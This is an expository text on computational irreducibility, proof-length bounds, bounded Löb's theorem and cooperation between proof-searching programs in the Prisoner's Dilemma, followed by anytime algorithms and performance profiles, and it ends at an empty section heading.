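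## What it costs to know the state at step n

We can settle any step-n statement about a concrete system by running the system for n steps and looking at its state, but for n = 10^30 no computer would finish in time to be useful. We don't need to run the chain prover. It has Pi at step n if and only if i ≤ n, so we can find out whether it has P7000 at step 10^30 by comparing a four-digit number with a 31-digit one. For the delayed prover, we first have to subtract a million. In both cases the work grows with the number of digits in n, not with n itself.

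### No general method is much faster than running

No single program can find a shortcut like this for every system. Suppose a program F takes the text of any program p and a number n, and determines in at most n/2 steps whether p, when given its own text, answers "yes" within n steps.

We can then build a program D for the same computer. When D receives the text of a program p, it runs F on p with n set to one trillion and gives the opposite answer. Running F takes at most half a trillion steps, and writing down the number and reversing the answer take a few more, so D finishes well within a trillion steps.

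We give D its own text as input. If F answers "yes", D answers "no", so F is wrong. If F answers "no", D answers "yes" in less than a trillion steps, so F is wrong. Therefore F cannot exist. This is the proof for the halting problem with a time limit added. A faster computer doesn't help, because D runs on the faster computer too, and F has to predict what D does there.

In 1965, Hartmanis and Stearns used this kind of argument to prove the *time hierarchy theorem*, which shows that programs can answer more questions if they have more time. In their version, D runs p for a limited number of steps and then gives the opposite answer. If a program always finishes within the limit, D gives a different answer from it when the input is that program's own text, so no program that fast can do D's job. D needs slightly more time than the limit because it has to keep track of the program it is running.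 For example, with inputs of length m, some functions can be computed in time proportional to m² × (log m)² but not in time proportional to m² (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*).

They conclude that we can't speed up a universal machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about (log n)². For a billion steps this factor is about 900, ignoring constants, so a general method would still need at least about a million steps. For the chain prover, we only have to compare the digits of two numbers.

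### Bounded halting

The *bounded halting problem* is to decide whether a given program stops within n steps on a given input. We can always solve it by running the program for up to n steps, but whether this counts as fast depends on how we write n. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the question, which includes the digits of n, and a 100-digit binary number can stand for about 10^30 steps.

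Deciding whether a program halts within n steps is complete for EXPTIME when n is written in binary. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in time at most exponential in some polynomial of the input's length. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. To translate a problem that some program solves within an exponential time limit, we change the program so that it halts only when the answer is "yes", then ask whether it halts within that limit. The limit takes only a few digits to write in binary. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution, so this one doesn't either. Unlike many results about hard problems, this doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

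If we write n in unary, as a row of n tally marks, the question is at least n symbols long, so running the program for n steps takes time polynomial in the question's length. The problem is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. But the program takes just as long to run as before, because we have only made the question longer. Writing a trillion tally marks takes about as long as running a trillion steps.

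The unary problem becomes NP-complete if the program can choose between several updates, as Jago's agents choose between rules, and we ask whether *some* series of choices makes it stop within n steps.

### Computational irreducibility

These results concern methods that have to work for every program. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) made a stronger claim about individual systems. He called a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out its behaviour is to simulate or observe it step by step. He argued that a computer is itself a physical system and can't work out its own future states faster than it reaches them, so any physical system that can act as a computer should be irreducible too. He suggested that most physical questions may be of this kind, and that the systems physicists can solve with a formula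 may be the exceptions.

His main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is an endless row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. If we start with one black cell, the pattern can spread by one cell in each direction per step, so row n has up to 2n + 1 cells to work out. Reaching row 1,000,000 takes about a trillion updates.

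For some rules we can avoid this work. In rule 158, one of Zwirn and Delahaye's examples, every even-numbered row n after the first consists of the block "black, black, black, white" repeated n/2 times, followed by one black cell. Row 1,000,000 is therefore 500,000 of these blocks and a black cell, and we can write it down without working out any earlier row.

Rule 30 has no obvious pattern of this sort. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If its left neighbour is black, it becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the middle column of cells, which looks random for at least the first billion steps. One question is whether finding the nth cell of the column requires work at least proportional to n. Running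 the rule for n steps takes about n² cell updates, so even a proof that the answer is "yes" would not rule out a much faster method.

We can always find a shortcut to late steps if the system has few possible states. Suppose we run rule 30 on a ring of 40 cells instead of an endless row. The ring has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within that many steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. To find its state at step 10^30, we run it until it repeats, then use division to find where in the cycle that step falls. In Wolfram's data, a ring of N cells that starts with one black cell has a cycle of roughly 2^(0.63N) steps, or about 39 million for 40 cells. Because the cycle length grows exponentially with N, this method soon becomes useless for larger rings.

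### Making the claim precise

The first difficulty with Wolfram's definition is that it requires us to go through every earlier state. Suppose we run rule 30 with black and white swapped and swap them back at the end. This program never visits rule 30's own states on the way, so by a strict reading it shows that rule 30 is reducible, even though it doesn't save any work. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) makes the same objection, that a definition should allow steps that are "not too different" from the system's own.

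Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility allows for programs that compute a system's states in a different form. They call a program an *approximation* of a simulation if it writes down a series of results r_1, r_2, r_3, … in order, and some fixed program P can convert each r_i into the system's true state at step i. The conversion must take much less time than the fastest simulation takes per step on average. A system is irreducible if every program that can compute its state at step n, for all n, is an approximation in this sense. The program that swaps the colours is an approximation if P can swap them back within the time limit. Going through the whole row takes P about as long as an update, so the colours would have to be stored in a form that is quicker to convert.

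They then prove that no program can find the state at step n of an irreducible system more than a constant factor faster than the fastest simulation. Take any program M that computes the state. Since the system is irreducible, M is an approximation, so adding a conversion by P each time M writes down a new r_i produces a genuine simulation. The conversions take up a negligible share of its time, so M takes about as long as this simulation, which can't be faster than the fastest one. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) refines the definition for functions on whole numbers, requiring the computation of f(n) to follow approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on in turn.

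This theorem doesn't apply to any single step. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for a particular n, the fastest program is always one that just prints the answer. Somebody has to find the answer before writing this program, but because the program exists, we can call a system irreducible only over a whole series of steps.

### When a particular system might have a shortcut

Whether we can find the state at step n without running every earlier step depends on the program and the starting state as well as on the machine. The diagonal argument shows that no single method can predict everything a universal machine might do. But a universal machine can also run the chain prover, and then we can predict its progress with a formula. So a system's ability to act as a computer isn't enough to show that it is irreducible.

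The same mistake is possible with the Collatz map, which halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. In 1972, John Conway proved that maps of this general type can imitate any computer, so no program can decide for all of them whether they eventually stop. As *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) explains, Conway's result doesn't make the Collatz problem itself undecidable, because the problem concerns only one map in the family. The paper therefore presents the irreducibility of the Collatz map only as a conjecture. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) makes a related point about complexity classes, which sort problems by how running time grows with input size. A machine with one fixed input doesn't belong to any of these classes, so we can't use them to determine whether it has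 a shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye left it open whether any particular system is irreducible by their definition. They proposed several candidates, including rule 30, rule 110 (which can act as a computer), the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the prime numbers. I think the powers of 2 and the primes clearly fail. We can get from 2 to 2^1,000,000 with 19 squarings and 6 doublings, instead of 999,999 doublings. With fast multiplication, the time to compute 2^n this way grows only slightly faster than n, while the time to write out every power up to 2^n grows as n². Some methods count the primes below a number in much less time than it takes to list them, which gives us a shortcut to the nth prime.

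A shortcut can also exist for a long time before anyone finds it. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe discovered a way to do it for binary digits, though his method still takes time at least proportional to n, so skipping the earlier digits doesn't save much. We should therefore be cautious about concluding that rule 30 has no shortcut just because people have looked for decades without finding one.

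### Proving a statement instead of running the system

We can also establish a step-n statement by proving it. In a theory with basic arithmetic, we can always do this by writing out the run, deriving each state from the previous one with the update rule. But this proof is at least as long as the run, so it saves no work over running the system.

A theory that allows proof by induction can give much shorter proofs for the chain prover. We prove that B_n = {P0, …, Pn} holds at step 0 and that each step preserves it, so the formula holds for every n. We then substitute the n we want. The proof for n = 10^30 is longer than the proof for n = 5 only because the number takes more digits to write.

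A stronger theory can greatly shorten proofs. Kurt Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. For every computable function f, some theorem has a proof of length k in the stronger theory but no proof of length f(k) or less in the weaker one. This holds for f(k) = 2^k and for computable functions that grow far faster.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short proof for the case of adding an axiom to a theory. Let S be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, let α be a sentence that S can't prove, and let T be S with α as an extra axiom. Suppose some computable function f limited the savings, so that any theorem of S with a T-proof of length k had an S-proof of length at most f(k).

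For any sentence φ, there is a short T-proof of "α or φ", because α is an axiom of T. If S can also prove "α or φ", then f gives a maximum length for the shortest proof, so we could decide whether S proves it by checking every proof up to that length. But S proves "α or φ" exactly when S together with "not α" proves φ, and no program can decide which sentences follow from a consistent theory of this strength. So f cannot exist.

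A stronger theory can shorten proofs of step-n statements only by a more limited amount, because the run itself always provides a proof. When n is written in binary, the run can be exponentially longer than the statement, so the stronger theory can shorten the proof at most exponentially.

### Theories with no short contradictions

We know both upper and lower bounds on proof length for one important family of statements. Let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof of a contradiction in the theory T has n or fewer symbols. This is a step-n statement about a prover that lists all proofs of up to n symbols by stage n. Checking it directly for n = 1,000,000, with proofs written in binary, would require going through more than 10^301,000 strings.

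We can instead ask how long a proof of Con_T(n) must be in T itself. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews the answers. In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved that the length is at least n^ε for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák later proved that it is at most a polynomial in n for many theories, including Peano arithmetic and the standard axioms of set theory. For certain theories with finitely many axioms, and an extra rule for naming an object once it has been proved to exist, the bounds narrow to about n/(log n)² and about n. For n = 1,000,000, the shortest proof then has between about 2,500 and a million symbols, ignoring constants.

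The lower bound comes from a sentence δ(n) that, like Gödel's unprovable sentence, refers to itself. It expresses that δ(n) has no proof in T of n or fewer symbols. If it had such a proof, T would also prove that the proof exists, and so that δ(n) is false, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, δ(n) is true and all its proofs in T are longer than n symbols. T also has a short proof that Con_T(m) implies δ(n), where m is somewhat larger than n. A very short proof of Con_T(m) would therefore give a proof of δ(n) with n or fewer symbols, which is impossible if T is consistent.

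The upper bound relies on the fact that a proof of n symbols can't contain very complicated sentences. T can define truth for sentences of limited complexity, though not for all its sentences at once. T can use this limited definition to prove that every line of a short proof is true, and therefore that the last line is not a contradiction. Because the argument covers all the short proofs together, it is much shorter than a list of them.

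*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses Friedman's bound to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If T could prove Con_T(n) for all n at once, we could substitute any particular n and get a proof whose length grows only as log n. For large n, this is shorter than n^ε, which Friedman's bound rules out. But a stronger theory that can prove T is consistent does have proofs of Con_T(n) of length about log n. Set theory, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so moving from Peano arithmetic to set theory shortens the proofs of these statements exponentially.

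A short proof is useful only to someone who trusts the theory it is in, since an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) imagines a sceptic, Ulphia, who finds only the finite statements meaningful and accepts only a weak theory S. To persuade her that looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is a waste of time, we would need a proof in S that every contradiction is too long for her to hope to find.

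Pudlák conjectures that this will be difficult. According to his conjecture, if T can prove that S is consistent, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of S's shortest proofs of Con_T(n). Any proof we could show Ulphia would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives a version in which T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. A proof of the conjecture would prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The condition on T is important because Pavel Hrubeš constructed true sentences that certain theories can't prove, but that we can add to them while keeping the finite consistency proofs short.

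### The fifth day of the logical induction algorithm

Unlike the chain prover, the logical induction algorithm LIA comes with no formula for its state on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues define each day's prices in terms of the prices on all earlier days, so the direct way to find the prices for day 5 is to work out days 1 to 4 first. They call LIA's running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The price of a sentence on day 5 is a definite number only once we fix both orders, the formal language, the deductive process (including what it has proved by each of the first five days) and the computer that runs the traders.

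The choice of computer affects the prices as well as the time it takes to find them. Each trader on the algorithm's list is a program paired with a polynomial. On day 5, the algorithm evaluates each polynomial at n = 5 and runs the program for that many steps. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trades that day. If the limit is 80 steps, a program that needs 60 steps on one computer and 100 on another will therefore trade only on the first.

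Each of the five traders that have joined by day 5 has infinitely many copies, one for each possible budget. The algorithm handles them by calculating an amount greater than any of the five traders could have lost so far. A budget above this amount doesn't change what a trader does, so the algorithm can combine all of a trader's copies with larger budgets into one.

The algorithm then searches for a table of prices that keeps the possible gain from the combined orders small enough. Suppose the orders mention 20 sentences and that multiples of 1/64 are precise enough. Each sentence then has 65 possible prices, so there are 65^20, or about 2 × 10^36, possible tables. For each table, the algorithm may have to check all 2^20 (about a million) ways of making the sentences true or false. It might find a suitable table early, depending on the sequence in which we chose to test them.

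All this makes LIA slow, but it doesn't show that LIA is irreducible. If the first hundred traders never trade, for example, we know without searching that every price is zero on day 5. We could also replace the search with a faster way to find suitable prices. The result would still be a logical inductor, but its prices on day 5 could differ if the new method found a different table than the search would have found first.

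Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is an implementation of the algorithm, written for simplicity rather than efficiency. Its example program makes two updates to the prices of a few sentences about the colour of the sky. After the first update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. These prices are incoherent because the first sentence implies the second, but the logical induction criterion allows any prices after one update.

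## Programs that search for proofs about each other within a limit

A program can't always predict even its own output. Suppose a program has to announce at step 500 whether it will output "yes" or "no" at step 1,000. We can write it to read its announcement at step 999 and output the opposite at step 1,000. The announcement is then wrong, whatever method the program used to make it. So no program that can contradict its announcements can guarantee that they are correct. The chain prover can announce at step 500 that it will add P1000 at step 1,000, but only because its update rule ignores the announcement. The SL7 agent in step-logic avoids the problem by describing only its previous step.

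Some true statements about a program's output likewise have no proof within a given length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give an example called AntiBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In a slightly simplified version, AntiBot searches all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that it will output "no". If it finds one, it outputs "yes", and otherwise "no". Any proof it found would therefore prove something false. So if the proof system proves only true sentences, AntiBot finds no such proof and outputs "no", and every proof that it does so is longer than k symbols. One such proof checks every candidate of up to k symbols and shows that none proves that AntiBot outputs "no". The self-referring sentence used to establish the lower bound on finite consistency proofs also has only proofs longer than the limit.

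### A game between programs that read each other's code

These limits matter when two programs each try to work out what the other will do. The standard example is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Critch (2016) uses in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a player gets:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
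|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. But each player gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. The players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs a choice. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. The copies cooperate, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. But the test is fragile, because adding a comment to either program makes both defect.

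*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with it, however that program is written, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

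It is less clear what FairBot does when it plays against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other cooperates, so at first sight each proof seems to depend on already having the other.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 settles the question. Let S be Peano arithmetic or a stronger theory, and let □φ be the sentence "φ has a proof in S". Then:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

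By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if φ has a proof in S, then φ" only when it can prove φ itself. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove this statement for every φ, even though we trust its proofs.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to S as an axiom. The new theory proves that φ has no proof in S. This is equivalent to the consistency of S together with "not φ", so the new theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. S and "not φ" therefore imply a contradiction, so S proves φ.

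Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If φ has a proof, FairBot cooperates by definition. S can prove this from FairBot's code, so S proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, S also proves φ, so both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". S proves □B → A and □A → B from the programs' code. A proof of "A and B" contains proofs of both parts, so S also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, S then proves "A and B".

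We could not run this FairBot, because its search for a proof has no limit. When it meets a program that always defects, there is no proof to find, so the search never ends.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

FairBot(k) searches proofs of up to k symbols for one that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It always stops, but the argument above no longer works as it stands, because the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might be longer than k symbols. Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length.

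Let □_m φ mean "φ has a proof of at most m symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. The conditions are:

- The proof system can represent every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and define abbreviations.
- If φ has a proof of m symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most E(m) symbols, for some computable function E.
- The limit f(k) is computable and grows faster than E(c × log k) for every constant c.

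If the system proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then there is a number K such that it also proves p(k) for every k > K.

For two copies of FairBot(k), p(k) is "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so the system can prove the required implication.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. For simplicity, suppose E(m) grows in proportion to m. We construct a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to:

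If ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) does have a proof of at most √k symbols.
2. Then the system can prove that it has one, in at most E(√k) symbols.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of p(k). Its length is at most √k + E(√k), plus a multiple of log k for the steps that join them. For large k, this is less than k.
4. FairBot(k) therefore finds a proof of p(k) and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
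5. We have shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k). But that is ψ(k) itself. So we have a single general proof of ψ(k) for all large k, and its length does not depend on k.
6. To prove ψ(k) for a particular k, we only have to substitute the digits of k into the general proof. For large k, the result is shorter than √k symbols, so the supposition in step 1 is true, and p(k) follows.

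The last step works because writing a limit k takes far fewer than k digits. If k is 10^100, it has 333 binary digits, while √k is 10^50.

Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and it must search through longer proofs when the other's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are above some threshold.

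### Why most people expect defection

Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot(k) does with a copy of itself when k is very large. At first, all of them either answered "defect" or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the same question. After five minutes discussing it in small groups, about 95% expected the program to find no proof within its limit and defect.

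The usual reason for expecting the two programs not to cooperate is an infinite regress. To prove that the first program cooperates, it seems we have to prove that it finds a proof that the second cooperates, which requires proving that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on. No finite proof could contain all these layers.

This would be right if a proof had to follow the search from one candidate to the next, but the proof above uses only the fact that a search up to k finds any proof of at most k symbols. The self-referring sentence ψ(k) replaces the endless layers with one.

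FairBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols, and whether one exists is settled before either program starts. It therefore doesn't have to wait for the other program to act, although people often think that neither program will make the first move.

The argument works whether or not cooperation is the better outcome. CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is FairBot(k) with the two choices swapped, so it defects only if it finds a proof that the other program defects. For large k, the same theorem applies to "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy", so two copies of CUPOD(k) defect, even though CUPOD(k) looks more generous than FairBot(k).

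Even people who know Löb's theorem well can miss this kind of circularity. Critch and colleagues describe a program, DIMCID(k), that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They say, as an easy example, that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, it defects against every program. If there is a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects, then "if I cooperate, the other program defects" follows at once, because its first half is false. DIMCID(k) finds this slightly longer proof and defects. So a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects would make it defect, whatever the other program does, and this is the condition that Löb's theorem requires.

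### How large the limit has to be

For small k, most people's answer, "defect", is correct. FairBot(10) defects against its copy because ten symbols are too few to prove anything useful. The answer changes to "cooperate" at some larger limit, but Critch's theorem does not give its value. The theorem gives only an eventual guarantee, that the copies cooperate for all k above some K.

Critch and colleagues ask what two copies of CUPOD(k) do when k is 10^12. Their theorem covers only "k large", so it doesn't strictly answer the question. They do estimate that a billion symbols (about 200,000 pages) should be plenty, in any reasonable proof system, to prove something much easier, namely that a program that always defects will defect.

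To find a valid K, we would have to specify every detail of the proof system and count the symbols in each part of the argument. Duclaux and colleagues did much of this work. They specified a version of Peano arithmetic with symbols for the two choices and checked their results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Critch had expected E(m) to grow in proportion to m in practical systems, and Critch and colleagues assumed this. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough in their system. That proof takes up about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines. But they too show that the thresholds exist without computing them.

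This polynomial strongly affects the limit the argument needs. Suppose the proof of ψ(k) had only 1,000 symbols. If E(m) were 100 × m, a limit k slightly above 100,000 might be enough. If E(m) were m^16, the argument would need a limit above 10^48. The programs might still cooperate at much smaller limits, since E(m) is only an upper bound on the length of the proof in step 2.

Unlike the waiting times of a logical inductor, a valid K is computable, because it is a single number for each proof system. Someone patient enough could calculate one from the proof.

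Other results about FairBot(k) hold for every k because they depend only on the system proving no false sentences, not on the lengths of proofs. For example, FairBot(k) is unexploitable, and it always defects against a program that always defects.

Duclaux and colleagues also found what FairBot(k) does against CUPOD(k) at every limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. FairBot(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) looks for a proof that FairBot(k) defects. The swap turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot(k) would cooperate even though CUPOD(k) had found a proof that FairBot(k) defects. The system proves only true statements, so both searches must fail. FairBot(k)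 therefore defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

| Opponent of FairBot(k) | FairBot(k) | Opponent | Limits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Every k |
| CUPOD(k) | Defects | Cooperates | Every k |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | All k above an unknown threshold |
| A copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | All k above an unknown threshold |

In principle, running the programs would settle the last two rows for any particular k, but searching every string of up to k symbols takes time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem holds whatever the order of the search, and that if both programs checked the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a better search method could run on an ordinary computer, and leave this as an open problem. But changing the order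 helps only when there is a proof to find, because FairBot(k) can't defect until it has ruled out every proof of up to k symbols.

### When cooperation depends on a failed search

A program can also cooperate because it failed to find a proof, which is harder for another program to verify. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that defects against CUPOD(k) and cooperates with every other program. It uses a proof search with limit k to check whether its opponent is CUPOD(k). When it meets FairBot(k), this search fails, so it cooperates. But FairBot(k) cooperates in return only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the program will cooperate. That proof has to show that a search of all proofs of up to k symbols fails.

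AntiBot shows that such a proof doesn't always fit within the limit, and it isn't known whether one fits in this case. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if one does, the system can also prove in about k symbols that none of its proofs of up to about k symbols reaches a contradiction. The known bounds on finite consistency proofs don't settle whether that is possible. Their collection of 12 programs has 78 possible pairings, including each program with itself. They determine the outcome of 69 for large k, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

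The same problem affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues propose as an improvement to FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. To avoid this, PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. Proving this about FairBot requires proving that one of its searches fails, which is impossible in Peano arithmetic without an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore looks for this second proof in the stronger theory that includes the axiom. Without limits on proof length, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy.

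Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with limits, given the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot(k) that looks for both proofs in the same system with the same limit. For large k, two copies cooperate if the proof that a search fails fits within k, and defect if it doesn't. Barasz and colleagues could still be right, because the right parameters could include a higher limit for the second proof. A stronger system for that proof might also help, since it can have much shorter proofs that a weaker system is consistent. But we can't assume that a result about unlimited search still holds when we add a limit.

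In one test, how the open cases were resolved made little difference. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations made up of eight kinds of program, in which programs that scored more points became more common. When they assumed that the undecided proofs were too long to fit within the limit, all 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, compared with 959 when they assumed that the proofs fit.

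### Simulating the opponent instead

A program could avoid proofs by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither stops.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a small random chance of stopping. With probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as the input and copies that program's choice. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last choice.

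Suppose the program meets a copy of itself and ε is 0.05. Each call has a 5% chance of ending the chain and a 95% chance of starting another call. The last call cooperates and every earlier call copies it, so both programs always cooperate. The expected number of calls, counting the first, is 1/0.05 = 20. The chance that a run needs more than n calls is:

0.95^n

For n = 100 this is about 0.6%, and for n = 270 it is less than one in a million. So we can calculate a sufficient number of calls for any acceptable chance of delay, which we can't yet do for the proof limit of FairBot(k). But no number of calls is certain to be enough. If we stopped each program after 100 calls and counted that as defection, the two copies would fail to cooperate with each other in about 1.2% of games.

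*A failed solution to open-source game theory* objects that these programs can take a long time to run. Raising ε shortens the runs, but it also makes the program cooperate more often with opponents that defect. With the payoffs above, a program that always defects gets an average of 1 + 2ε points against it. Setting ε to 0.25 reduces the expected number of calls to four, but the defector then averages 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.5, defecting earns 2 points, as much as cooperating, so the other player no longer has a reason to cooperate.

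FairBot(k) never takes this risk, but it can cooperate only with programs it can prove something about. A simulating program only needs to be able to run the other program.

Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. If FairBot has a proof that the simulating program will cooperate with it, FairBot cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, whether it does so straight away or copies FairBot. Its cooperation therefore follows from there being a proof of it, so Löb's theorem applies again.

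Simulation works less well with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that each program in a three-player game has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. For ε = 0.05 this average is 1.9, so the expected number of simulations nearly doubles at each level, exceeding 600 at the tenth, and the programs may never stop.

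## Measuring the quality of answers against the time allowed

When we can't prove what a program will have achieved after n steps, we can run it on a sample of problems and measure the results. This is easiest with *anytime algorithms*, a term Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. We can stop an anytime algorithm at any time and get an answer, and its answers improve in a regular way the longer it runs. We can also pause and resume it with almost no overhead.

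Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The robot first sees an object when it comes out from behind a partition, and has to classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the belt may speed up. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A program that needs exactly four seconds per object would be no use when the robot has only three.

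A *performance profile* gives the quality of a program's answers as a function of the time we allow it. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes. A one-shot program's answer has no value until a certain time and full value from then on. A program with diminishing returns gains no more from each extra second than it did from the one before.

If several objects are on the belt and the profiles have diminishing returns, the robot can use a simple method to divide its time. It splits the time into short slices and works backwards from the last deadline, giving each slice to the object that would gain most from it among those with later deadlines. With short enough slices, the result is as close to the best possible as we like. Dean and Boddy treat the time for this calculation as negligible. In the example of Nell and the train, even working out whether there was time to plan could take too long.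 A profile measured in advance reduces much of that work to looking up a number.

### Choosing when to stop

Suppose a program plans delivery routes, and we score each route out of 100. We test it on a sample of problems, half easy and half hard, and subtract 5 points for each second of delay.

| Seconds | Easy problems | Hard problems | Average | Average minus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
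| 1 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 94 | 46 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 96 | 68 | 82 | 67 |
| 4 | 97 | 79 | 88 | 68 |
| 5 | 97 | 85 | 91 | 66 |
| 6 | 97 | 87 | 92 | 62 |

If we have to choose one stopping time for all problems, the best is four seconds. We deduct 5 points for each second, and the fourth second adds 6 points to the average, while the fifth adds only 3. If we deducted 10 points per second, we should stop after three. The routes would still be improving, but *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) notes that in many applications computing the best answer is either infeasible or not worth the expense.

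Deciding whether to run a program for another second by comparing that second's gain with its time penalty works only when returns diminish. Suppose a program scores 0 for the first three seconds and 90 from the fourth. The comparison would stop it early because the next second adds nothing, but running it for four seconds is worth 70 points, which is 90 minus a time penalty of 20.

The average also hides the difference between easy and hard problems. After one second, the program could check its score. If the score is 90, it should stop, for a net score of 85. If it is 10, it should run for five seconds, for a net score of 60. The average net score is then 72.5 instead of 68. To plan this, we need a profile that gives the distribution of scores at each time, and to know how a low early score usually develops.

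We also need the distribution of scores if answers must meet a minimum standard. Suppose one route planner scores 80 on every problem, and another scores 100 on four problems out of five and 0 on the fifth. Both average 80. If a usable route must score at least 70, the first planner always succeeds and the second fails on a fifth of the problems. If it must score at least 90, the first planner always fails and the second still succeeds on four problems out of five.

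### Programs that need to know the deadline

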